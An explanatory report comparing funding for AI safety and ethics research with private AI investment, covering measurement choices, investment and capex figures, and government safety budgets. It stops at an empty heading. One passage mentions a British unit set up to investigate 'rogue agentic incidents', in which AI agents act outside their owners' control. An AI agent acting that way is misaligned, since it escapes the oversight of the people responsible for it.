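# Funding for AI safety and ethics compared with private investment in AI

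## What is being compared when AI safety funding is set against AI investment?

Investors and technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on artificial intelligence (AI). Research into how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it receives far less. People often compare the two using a funding ratio, which is AI investment divided by safety or ethics funding for a stated year, place and definition. Both figures depend on choices about whose money to count, which research to include and when to count a pledge as spending.

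### Who pays for AI

Private AI investment is the money that venture capital firms and other outside investors spend on stakes in AI companies that do not trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $40 billion this way in a single round in March 2025. The usual source for the total is a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure of $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, of which $285.9 billion went to companies in the United States. The survey also gives a wider figure of $581.7 billion for corporate investment, which adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The wider figure is a poorer guide to new work on AI, since a merger may only change who owns an existing company.

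Listed technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet are the second large source of money for AI. Their capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets and here mainly means data centres and chips, is not counted as private AI investment. Adding the two can count the same data centre twice, because a young AI company often spends its investors' money on renting computers from a cloud provider that has already reported the cost of building them.

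Governments also fund AI research, buy AI products and sometimes invest in AI companies. In the United States, most government grants for AI come from the health department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), while the Defense Department dominates AI contracts. In China, state-run guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI leaves this money out of its private investment totals. Very little of this government money is safety funding by default. If a defence ministry's contract for AI software is counted at all, it should be counted as AI investment.

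### Safety research, ethics research and the work in between

AI safety and AI ethics developed into distinct fields from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI systems to practical use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both to older work on engineering accidents and the ethics of technology.

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, misuse or loss of control. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of building AI that does what people intend and stays under their oversight. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have an alignment project on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers step by step during training to reduce its errors. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on. Silverstein and a colleague designed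 an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The Stanford team will test it at a meaningful scale and see whether developers can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The project appears in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests the most advanced AI models and funds safety research.

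AI ethics research covers fairness, privacy, accountability and the social effects of AI systems. Much of it began with products already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a well-known case from 2019, when Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a health algorithm in use referred too few Black patients. Obermeyer's team studied an existing system and the people it was failing, whereas Silverstein and Ganguli are working on a danger they expect to grow with future models.

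Some research is both AI safety and AI ethics. Developers use safety techniques such as alignment training and "detoxification" to stop language models from producing harmful or abusive text. Silva cites papers which found that these techniques harm speakers of African American English. A grant to fix this problem would fund safety research, because a safety technique is malfunctioning, and also ethics research, because the harm falls on one group of speakers. The researchers presented their papers as ethics, so anyone who sorts funding by label would count all of it as ethics funding.

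The overlap extends well beyond this case. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Self-improving AI systems came up almost only in safety papers, and algorithmic management of workers almost only in ethics papers. Both fields worked on explaining how models reach their outputs, teaching models human values, and governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe a struggle between the fields over scarce attention and funding, which is a reason for some caution when either side draws the boundary.

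The definition of AI safety also changes over time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. The first edition, published a year earlier, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Someone who classified grants by each edition's scope would record a fall in safety funding from one year to the next, even if no funder had changed its grants.

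Many public funders avoid the choice by using a broader label, trustworthy AI, which covers robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (whether people can understand its decisions), fairness and privacy. For *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, took a random sample of 500 grants from the NSF's computer science directorate for 2018 to 2022 and sorted the AI projects by hand. It estimated that 10 to 15% of the AI money in a typical year went to projects with one of these four aims as their main purpose. The share over the whole period was about 18% if projects with such an aim in second or third place are included.

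One of their examples is a project to make an image-recognition model learn useful patterns instead of spurious ones. The federation classifies that project as "robustness/safety". Silva, who reserves "safety" for work on highly capable systems, would classify it as reliability, outside both safety and ethics. Neither classification is wrong, but a safety total that includes all robustness research measures something different from one that leaves it out, so readers of a funding ratio need to know which total it uses.

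### Who pays for the research

Governments, foundations and AI companies pay for safety and ethics research. The companies make gifts to outside researchers and also pay for their own safety staff and the computing time those staff use. Most companies do not publish what they spend internally. When a privately held company pays its safety team with investors' money, that money is both AI investment and safety funding. Investment data do not separate out the safety spending. For example, the largest category Stanford HAI reports, at $143.2 billion in 2025, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance.

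Public funding here means money from governments and public research councils, while money from foundations is philanthropic funding. Public funding comes from taxpayers, and a legislature can redirect it. Donors and trustees control philanthropic funding and may leave the field when their interests change. The distinction matters most in arguments about what the state should do, because foundation grants are evidence of how much gets paid for without the state, and counting them as public money hides that evidence.

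Funds often combine public, philanthropic and company money. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme with more than £27 million. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. So at least a fifth of this government-run fund is company money. A tally that lists £27 million as British government funding and £5.6 million as OpenAI's counts the £5.6 million twice. The smaller AI Safety Fund also has mixed sources. AI developers and philanthropic partners set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

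### How one grant yields several ratios

An invented example shows how the accounting terms affect the comparison. In January a foundation announces $6 million over three years for AI safety research at a university, with $4.5 million in cash and $1.5 million in cloud computing credits. By December it has paid out $1 million in cash, and the university has used $200,000 of the credits. Investors in the same country put $600 million into AI that year, and nobody else funds safety research.

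| What counts as safety funding | Amount | Funding ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The whole three-year promise | $6 million | 100 to 1 |
| One year's share of the promise | $2 million | 300 to 1 |
| Cash paid and credits used in the year | $1.2 million | 500 to 1 |
| Cash paid in the year | $1 million | 600 to 1 |

The $6 million is a commitment, or money promised over several years, while the $1 million is a disbursement, or money paid out. The $600 million is a yearly flow, so comparing it with the $6 million makes the gap look six times smaller than comparing it with the $1 million actually paid. The credits are in-kind support, meaning computing time, model credits or staff time that a funder gives instead of cash, at a value the funder sets. Spare computing capacity may cost the funder much less than the stated price, and a university cannot use it to pay a researcher's salary.

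Published figures have all of these problems. Stanford HAI, in a summary of its chapter on *Policy and Governance*, sets twelve years of US public money for AI against a single year of private investment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the Alignment Project's original size beside the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, gave to technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. That comparison matches the whole of a new fund with one year of an established funder's grants. (Transformer, a news outlet, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.)

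Governments can end up paying far less than the reported value of their contracts. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) puts the "potential value" of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, up from $4.3 billion in 2024. Potential value is the most the department could pay under the contracts. European governments often publish only the maximum value of their long-term purchasing agreements, while US records show obligations, the sums an agency has legally bound itself to pay. Stanford HAI therefore reports the two regions separately.

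The UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a headline figure of over £15 million. *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government's announcement, lists grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. The government did not say whether the headline figure included the credits. In February 2026 the programme announced a second round for that summer. It later told applicants on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the UK AI Security Institute still expected to offer other academic grants. The Alignment Project now describes £27 million as awarded, which is firmer than "available" but does not show how much researchers have received.

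### Size, shortage and the role of government

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions and the accounting, and the ratio for some year came out at 1,000 to 1, that would show only how large the gap is. People often use the ratio as if it also showed whether safety research is short of money and whether a government should supply more of it.

A wide gap between AI investment and safety funding does not necessarily mean that safety is underfunded. A construction company spends far more on concrete and steel than on checking the design, and the ratio is not evidence of whether the building will stand. AI investment likewise pays for many chips and buildings. A claim of underfunding needs evidence that another dollar of safety research would prevent more than a dollar's worth of harm, or at least do more good than the same dollar would elsewhere.

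Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of UK AISI, made a claim of this kind in July 2025 when he called alignment "under-resourced" because progress was too slow relative to the pace of AI development. This is the right type of argument because it is based on need, but he did not estimate what more money would achieve, and his institute was launching a fund at the time. The response to the fund is somewhat better evidence. It drew more than 800 applications and supported 60 projects, so researchers would evidently take more money if it were available. However, the institute judged only 101 proposals good enough to develop into full applications, so it may have turned away few strong projects.

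Proof that AI safety research is underfunded would not settle who should fund it. Foundations could give more, or a legislature could require companies to do the research at their own expense. The usual argument for public funding is market failure, which occurs when buyers and sellers following their own interests produce too much or too little of something for society as a whole. This might apply to safety research if AI accidents hurt people other than the buyer and seller, or if rivals could use findings they had not paid for.

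The Federation of American Scientists suggests that industry may have too little incentive to pursue many kinds of trustworthy AI research, notes that academics could do the work, and recommends that the NSF increase its funding. The recommendation makes sense only if companies would leave the research undone and public grants would add to private spending instead of replacing it. The federation's count of grants can't establish either condition, because the share of a government budget that goes to trustworthy AI doesn't show what companies would have paid for anyway.

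## How much private money goes into AI?

Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $344.7 billion. Another measure of the private money going into AI is capital expenditure (capex). Four listed companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026. Neither figure measures spending on AI research.

### Stanford's count of investment deals

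Stanford HAI takes its investment figures from Quid, a data company that searches news, company records and patent databases. The total for private AI investment includes venture capital and private equity deals in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, recovered to $151.5 billion in 2024 and then more than doubled.

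Quid found 5,505 deals in 2025, of which 324 had no disclosed amount. Stanford HAI puts the average deal at $66.5 million. Multiplying that average by the 5,181 deals with a known amount gives almost exactly the published total, so the undisclosed deals seem to count as zero. This makes the total too low, though probably not by much, since very large deals tend to become news.

Our World in Data, a website that charts data from other organisations, notes that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which sometimes raises the totals for particular years. Part of the difference between the latest total and one from an old edition of the survey may therefore come from better coverage rather than growth.

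The $285.9 billion for the United States is the amount invested in American companies, some of it by foreign investors.

### The CSET series

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compiles its own series on AI investment from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and investments. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), CSET counts only deals in which the investor receives a share of the company. It includes mergers and acquisitions, which Stanford HAI excludes from private investment. Large technology companies appear in the series as investors but never as recipients.

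Around 40% of the deals have no disclosed amount. CSET estimates the value of each from comparable deals, so a good part of its series is estimated. Stanford appears to leave these deals out, which would make its total slightly too low.

Our World in Data warns that the series understates global spending on AI. CSET leaves out loans, grants, government funding, companies' spending on their own research and infrastructure, and all investment in listed companies. Those omissions don't matter to someone who only wants to know how much private AI companies raised, but two other gaps do. The "world" total covers only the countries in CSET's data. *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the documentation from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, also acknowledges that Crunchbase misses some companies with a low public profile.

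The series can also overstate investment in AI. CSET uses a deliberately broad definition of an AI company, and once a company qualifies, all the investment in it counts. For example, if a logistics firm that uses some machine learning raised $200 million, mostly to buy lorries, the full amount could be added to the AI total.

Our World in Data shows the series in 2021 dollars to remove the effect of inflation. US consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so Stanford's $344.7 billion would be roughly $290 billion in 2021 dollars. Dividing an inflation-adjusted figure like this by this year's grants in today's dollars will understate the gap.

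Crunchbase's count is in current dollars, which makes it easier to compare with Stanford's. AI companies raised $211 billion in 2025, up from $114 billion in 2024, according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026). The 2025 figure is about two fifths lower than Stanford HAI's. Most of the difference is in the United States, where Crunchbase counts $166 billion and Stanford HAI $285.9 billion. My best guess is that deals are classified differently. Quid may count some large American deals that Crunchbase does not regard as AI or as venture funding, but the published totals do not settle this.

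### How a few large rounds move the total

Only 28 of the 5,505 deals in Stanford's data for 2025 exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024. But large rounds account for most of the money. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 77% of AI funding in 2025, according to Crunchbase.

OpenAI's $40 billion round equals about 12% of Stanford's world total, if Quid counts all of it in 2025. Without it, private AI investment would have doubled from 2024 instead of rising by 127.5%. A single round can change a smaller national total even more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $13 billion in September 2025, more than the $12.4 billion Stanford HAI records for all private AI companies in China combined that year.

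Annual totals count a large funding round in the year the deal is signed, though the company can take years to spend the money. Signing in January instead of December moves the whole amount into the next year's total. An average over several years is steadier. Stanford's figures for 2023 to 2025 average about $200 billion a year, well below the total for 2025 alone.

The 2026 total will probably be much higher. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Crunchbase counted roughly $300 billion of venture funding in the first quarter of 2026, including $235 billion for late-stage companies raising $100 million or more. Those figures cover every industry, but AI companies received half of all venture capital in 2025.

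### Capital expenditure

Listed companies report their capital expenditure (capex) every quarter and usually tell investors what they expect to spend over the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up these forecasts for the four largest spenders. The total was at least $640 billion in January 2026 and between $720 billion and $745 billion by July. After the third-quarter results in October, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The top of the combined range fell by $5 billion, to $740 billion, because other companies were late delivering capacity to Microsoft.

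The four had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter. The Financial Times put the third quarter slightly lower, at $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Almost all of the difference is in the figure for Amazon, where Fitzgerald includes finance leases (contracts to use equipment for much of its working life and pay in instalments).

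Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon also pays for warehouses and delivery vans. Many of the cloud business's customers only store files or run a website. The companies do not publish a separate figure for AI, so people often treat all their capex as AI spending. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* estimates that major technology companies spent about $420 billion on "AI infrastructure" in 2025. The four companies' total capex was running at $113 billion a quarter by that autumn, or about $450 billion a year, so the estimate appears to count nearly all capex as AI spending.

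Capex figures for individual companies also need checking. Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 capex at more than $150 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Google spent about $24 billion in the third quarter of that year, and four quarters at that rate would total less than $100 billion.

The four-company total leaves out other large builders. SpaceX, which is developing the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026. It went public in June, so new money from its shareholders no longer counts as private AI investment either. Meta also plans to rent data centres in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion to build. It has agreed to pay 20%, and its partners will pay the other $33 billion or so, which will not count as Meta's capex.

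### Research budgets and computing bills

Listed companies publish what they spend on research and development but generally do not say how much of it is for AI. A search engine company's research budget can pay for AI models, phone hardware and mapping software, and the same engineer may work on two of them. Investment deals do not reveal research spending either. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. Google thus gained research talent without buying the company or a data centre.

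*Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates AI investment in European Union countries from national accounts instead of investment deals. This method includes research that companies pay for out of their own revenue, which deal data miss. It covers skills, research and development, data and equipment, and other intellectual property such as software. For each type of spending, the paper uses patents, university programmes and workforce statistics to estimate the share that concerns AI. In simplified form, if an industry spends €10 billion on research and 8% of its research is about AI, the method counts €800 million. The result depends heavily on the estimated AI share, and a share of patents is only a rough guide to a share of spending.

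Stanford HAI, using figures collected by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion. Most of this went on renting capacity from cloud companies. These totals include inference, the computing needed to answer users' requests, as well as research and training, so they grow when a chatbot becomes more popular even if its maker does no extra research.

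OpenAI has promised to spend far more in future. In September 2025 it signed a five-year, $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle that starts in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year to one supplier, almost four times OpenAI's whole computing bill for 2025. OpenAI is also a partner in Stargate, a joint venture that plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. Both commitments may still change. Google had committed to even more at the end of September 2026, with $924 billion of agreed future purchases.

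| Measure | Year | Scope | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | Venture capital and private equity deals worldwide | $344.7 billion |
| Private AI investment, US (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | The same deals, for companies in the United States | $285.9 billion |
| Corporate AI investment (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | Adds mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings | $581.7 billion |
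| AI company funding (Crunchbase, in TechBriefly) | 2025 | Funding rounds in the database that CSET also uses | $211 billion |
| Capex forecast (Fitzgerald) | 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, for all purposes | $720–740 billion |
| Capex to date (Fitzgerald) | January–September 2026 | The same four companies, with finance leases | Over $515 billion |
| Computing bills (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, research and inference | $23.1 billion |

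### Where the measures overlap

Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI laboratory, which spends $4 billion on staff and $6 billion on renting computers from a cloud company. The rent covers the $5 billion the cloud company spends on building a data centre, plus $1 billion for electricity and profit. The $10 billion appears in the investment data, the $6 billion in the laboratory's computing bill and the $5 billion in the cloud company's capex. Adding these figures gives $21 billion, although investors put in only $10 billion, which paid for everything.

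In practice, the money is harder to trace because it comes from several sources. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay their cloud bills from sales, which were running at about $25 billion and $19 billion a year, respectively, around the start of 2026. Cloud companies build data centres for thousands of customers and usually pay for them before the rent arrives. Subtracting the laboratories' cloud bills from capex therefore would not correct the combined total.

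Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations produced, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they spent less than two thirds of their operating cash this way. The companies are now borrowing more, and together with Oracle they sold $218 billion of bonds over the same nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. When a company uses bond proceeds to build a data centre, counting both the bond and the building would count the same money twice.

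Money invested in AI can return to the investor. Meta plans to raise $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell chips for AI. If one of these companies buys Meta's securities and Meta spends the money on that company's chips, the chipmaker has helped fund its own sales.

### Which measure to use

Private AI investment is the best guide to how much new money AI companies can attract. It is a weaker measure of what they can spend, since they also have revenue, loans and cash from earlier years. For a single company, cash and expected income would be more useful than the latest funding round.

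Capex is better for estimating the physical resources that go into AI, although some of it serves other purposes. It also overstates what a company uses up in a year, because the assets last longer than that. About 65% of Google's technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which Google expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If all of Google's $51.4 billion of capex that quarter followed this split, spreading it over those lifespans would give a cost of $6 billion to $8 billion a year for the first six years.

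The best measure of research effort would be the amount companies spend on researchers' pay and the computing they use. It would also be the fairest figure to compare with grants for safety research, because both would pay for research. No company in the table publishes this figure for AI alone. The nearest substitute is the $23.1 billion in computing bills, but that total includes the cost of serving customers and leaves out salaries and every company except OpenAI and Anthropic.

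## How much do governments spend on AI safety research?

Governments spend billions of dollars a year on AI, mostly to develop or use it. The amount that clearly goes to safety is far smaller: tens of millions of dollars a year each in Britain and the United States, and less than $10 million each in Canada and Australia. In October 2026, Britain announced a large increase.

### Public money for AI of every kind

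Stanford HAI estimates that the US government spent $20.4 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024. Grants made up $15.9 billion of this and ordinary contracts $3.9 billion. About $650 million went through "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that agencies often use for prototypes. Of the total, 72% was spent in the last three years, including about $5.9 billion in 2024.

Stanford HAI calculates these totals by adding up agencies' obligations from the point when AI first appears in an award. If an old defence contract took on an AI task in 2021, only the money from 2021 onwards would count. But a project doesn't have to be mainly about AI to be included. The health department awarded about 42% of the grant money in 2024, and much of that probably paid for medical research that uses AI as a tool.

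*Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on AI research and development outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Stanford HAI counts about $4.9 billion in grants for 2024, excluding the Defense Department. Stanford HAI's figure is probably higher mainly because it includes more projects that only apply AI, though the years also differ slightly.

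Either figure is well below what the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress set up, recommended in 2021. The commission wanted non-defence AI research funding to double every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was about a fifth of that year's target. The target covered all AI research, so Congress could have met it while spending very little on safety.

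Stanford HAI's total for Europe over the same twelve years is $3.7 billion, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. It covers only contracts, because European countries do not publish grant records systematically. That is fairly close to the American total for contracts and other transaction agreements, about $4.6 billion, though far below the full American total of $20.4 billion, which includes grants. Neither contract total is a good measure of research spending. Government bodies placed 63% of Europe's AI contracts by value in 2024, and many of them were presumably buying software and services for their own use.

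Research budgets are more relevant, but they rarely list safety spending separately. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to a text on UKPOL, a website that republishes political statements. Singapore has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030. An MP asked the country's digital ministry how the government would divide the money between fundamental research, applied research and talent development (MDDI, 2026). A safety project could fall under any of the three, so the S$1 billion total gives no basis for estimating safety spending.

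### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has the largest budget of the government AI safety institutes discussed here. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. This is 12% of the £2 billion the government allocated to its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan also includes up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

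The government's research and development settlement runs for four years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). If the institute's £240 million covers the same period, it averages £60 million a year, close to the usually quoted figure of £66 million. Both figures are budgets, so actual spending could be lower.

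Only part of this money pays for research. The AI Security Institute does its own research and funds outside researchers, but it also tests models and advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT.

Testing and research are hard to separate. If the institute develops a reliable way to measure whether a new model would help someone attack a power station, that is research, and the method may be useful to other laboratories. Running the same test on the next ten models is closer to inspection. A strict count of research would leave out the routine tests and the advice to ministers, so £60 million is too high a figure for research alone.

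Grants to outside researchers are easier to classify. In March 2025 the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on problems such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The larger Alignment Project has £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes it as a consortium distributing "up to £27m", but the government had announced "over £27 million" a few weeks earlier.

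Apart from OpenAI's £5.6 million, the Alignment Project has about £21.4 million from other backers, some of which are not governments. Even if the British government had paid all of that, it would have spent about £26.4 million on the project and the Challenge Fund together, less than half of the institute's budget for one year. The institute seems to spend most of its money on its own staff, computing and tests.

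### The British package of October 2026

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, and the Budget confirmed it a few days later. The Treasury says the money will support testing, research and the development of technical standards, but its entry for the £120 million doesn't specify the period it covers. The money would raise the institute's average yearly budget from £60 million to £90 million if spread over four years, or to £120 million if spread over two.

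Another item in the package may indicate the timetable. The Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, lists £23 million for an AI Economics Institute, which appears to be the same money. At £10 million a year, that would last a little over two years, until about spring 2029. On the same timetable, the AI Security Institute would get roughly £50 million more a year. This is only an inference, and the Treasury may have set a different timetable for the AI Security Institute.

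techUK, which had asked the government to increase the institute's funding, puts the package's total for "AI security" at more than £415 million. It would be a mistake to report all of this as AI safety funding. The £120 million for the institute is 29% of the total, and the rest pays mostly for defences that use AI:

- £165 million goes to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.
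- £70 million goes to a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure.
- £60 million goes to the first phase of a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for cyber defence.

These programmes could reduce the damage if somebody used AI to design a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. But they would be just as useful against a natural epidemic or a human hacker, and they don't make AI systems any safer. Counting them as AI safety funding would mean counting a good deal of ordinary public health and cybersecurity spending too.

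A further £40 million is harder to classify as research spending. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget will establish a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", meaning cases in which AI agents act outside their owners' control. This is AI safety work, but it resembles accident investigation more than research. Its findings might still be valuable to researchers, who have few well-documented incidents to study.

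The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments" for the laboratory. The government is providing only £100 million of this. The rest is in-kind support from OpenAI and Anthropic, in the form of model credits worth up to £200 million.

The institute will have to spend its new money during a reorganisation, because Andy Burnham's government has disbanded its parent department, DSIT, and is replacing it with a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes 12 months and asked for assurances that the institute could keep up its momentum. If hiring slows, the institute could spend less than its budget for a year or more.

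### The United States

The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a federal measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Published figures for CAISI's yearly budget are $10 million and $15 million. They may differ because they cover different years or because one includes money that NIST adds. Even the higher figure is about a fifth of the British institute's budget. CAISI spends the money mainly on testing AI models and developing standards, so its budget is a poor measure of American safety research.

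Research grants are probably a larger source of money. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the best-documented funder, but it does not publish a total for safety. The Federation of American Scientists' hand-sorted sample for fiscal 2018 to 2022 allows a rough estimate, though the estimate depends on the method used.

The federation ran a deliberately broad search for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which found about 1,000 grants a year, and sampled 100 from each year. Many of the grants found were not really about AI, so the federation discarded any such grants from the sample. It then used titles and abstracts to assign each remaining grant one main purpose, which could be any of the four trustworthy AI aims, improving what AI can do, or applying AI in another field.

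Robustness received about 6% of the AI funding in a typical year and interpretability about 2%. Fairness, which belongs with ethics research, also received about 2%. Privacy's share grew quickly, from 0.1% to about 5% according to the federation's summary, or from under 1% to over 6% according to its detailed findings. The combined share of all four showed no trend. If privacy grew that much, the combined share of the other three must have fallen, unless the changes are partly noise.

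These figures may well be noisy. Each year's sample contained at most 100 AI grants, so one or two grants could account for 2% of the money, and a single large award could double that share. Sorting the grants into categories also required judgement. One of the federation's examples of interpretability is a project to find out which features of a résumé make a ranking algorithm score it highly, which a researcher who studies discrimination in hiring might well call fairness. A university computing cluster counted as improving AI's capabilities, even though safety researchers might use it.

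The federation says the NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research. Robustness and interpretability together received about 8% in the computer science directorate. If the rest of the NSF gives safety the same share, the total would be about $64 million a year. The true figure is probably lower, since other directorates have more reason to fund applications of AI in their own fields.

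The estimate varies several-fold with the definition used. The NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, cost only about $20 million a year, and part of that was for fairness. Including projects with only a partial focus on one of the four aims would raise the share to 18%, or $144 million a year. For AI safety research as a separate field, $64 million is a more reasonable estimate than either, though it includes all robustness research.

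The estimate is also old, so it excludes newer programmes such as AI Forge, which the NSF runs with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. It leaves out grants from every other federal agency too.

Future NSF funding is uncertain because the White House has proposed cutting the agency's budget to $4.0 billion, less than half its recent level, though Congress decides the final amount. If Congress agreed and safety research were cut proportionally, the $64 million would fall to around $30 million. The NSF could protect AI research by cutting other sciences more deeply, but that would not necessarily protect the safety research within it.

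### Canada and Australia

Canada's AI safety institute has C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Australia's has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The Australian figures come from *AI on a budget*, a news report by Dudley-Nicholson on a hearing where David Pocock, an independent senator, complained that the institute was getting much less than its peers.

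Pocock had a point, but the figures as presented exaggerate it. The report compares Australia's A$3.5 million for the financial year then under way with Britain's A$120 million a year, a ratio of 34 to 1. The Australian institute was still recruiting, and its budget for the other three years averages about A$8.8 million. Using the four-year average, the ratio is 16 to 1. Britain also has about two and a half times as many people, so it spends roughly six times as much per person.

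The Australian institute will monitor and test AI systems and recommend responses to the risks. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, said it would advise the government rather than act as a regulator, and he expected it to grow stronger over time. A budget of this size can pay for a small team of specialists but leaves little for research grants.

### Spending by country

Adding up the amounts below would give a misleading total, because they cover different periods and some of them overlap. For example, Canadian and Australian public bodies contribute to the Alignment Project, so part of their money may be counted twice. Even a corrected sum would not be a world total, because the European Union, Japan, South Korea and China also have public bodies that work on AI safety.

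| Country and recipient | Amount | Period | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute, 2025 settlement | £240 million | Probably four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Testing, research, grants and administration |
| UK: AI Security Institute, October 2026 addition | £120 million | Perhaps until spring 2029 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| UK and partners: Alignment Project | About £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | First round of 60 projects | Research grants |
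| UK: Challenge Fund | £5 million | Launched March 2025 | Research grants |
| US: CAISI | $10–15 million | One year | Testing and standards |
| US: NSF grants for robustness and interpretability | About $64 million (rough estimate) | One year, using shares from 2018 to 2022 | Research |
| Canada: AI safety institute | C$50 million | Five years | The institute as a whole |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Four years | Monitoring, testing and advice |
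| Singapore: public AI research | Over S$1 billion | 2025 to 2030 | AI research of every kind, with no separate safety figure |

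## How much do foundations and AI companies spend on safety?

Philanthropic funders gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. One organisation, Coefficient Giving, provides more than half of the money in both years. AI companies also fund their own safety work. By a rough estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic alone spend between $370 million and $2.4 billion a year on it.

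### The main funders

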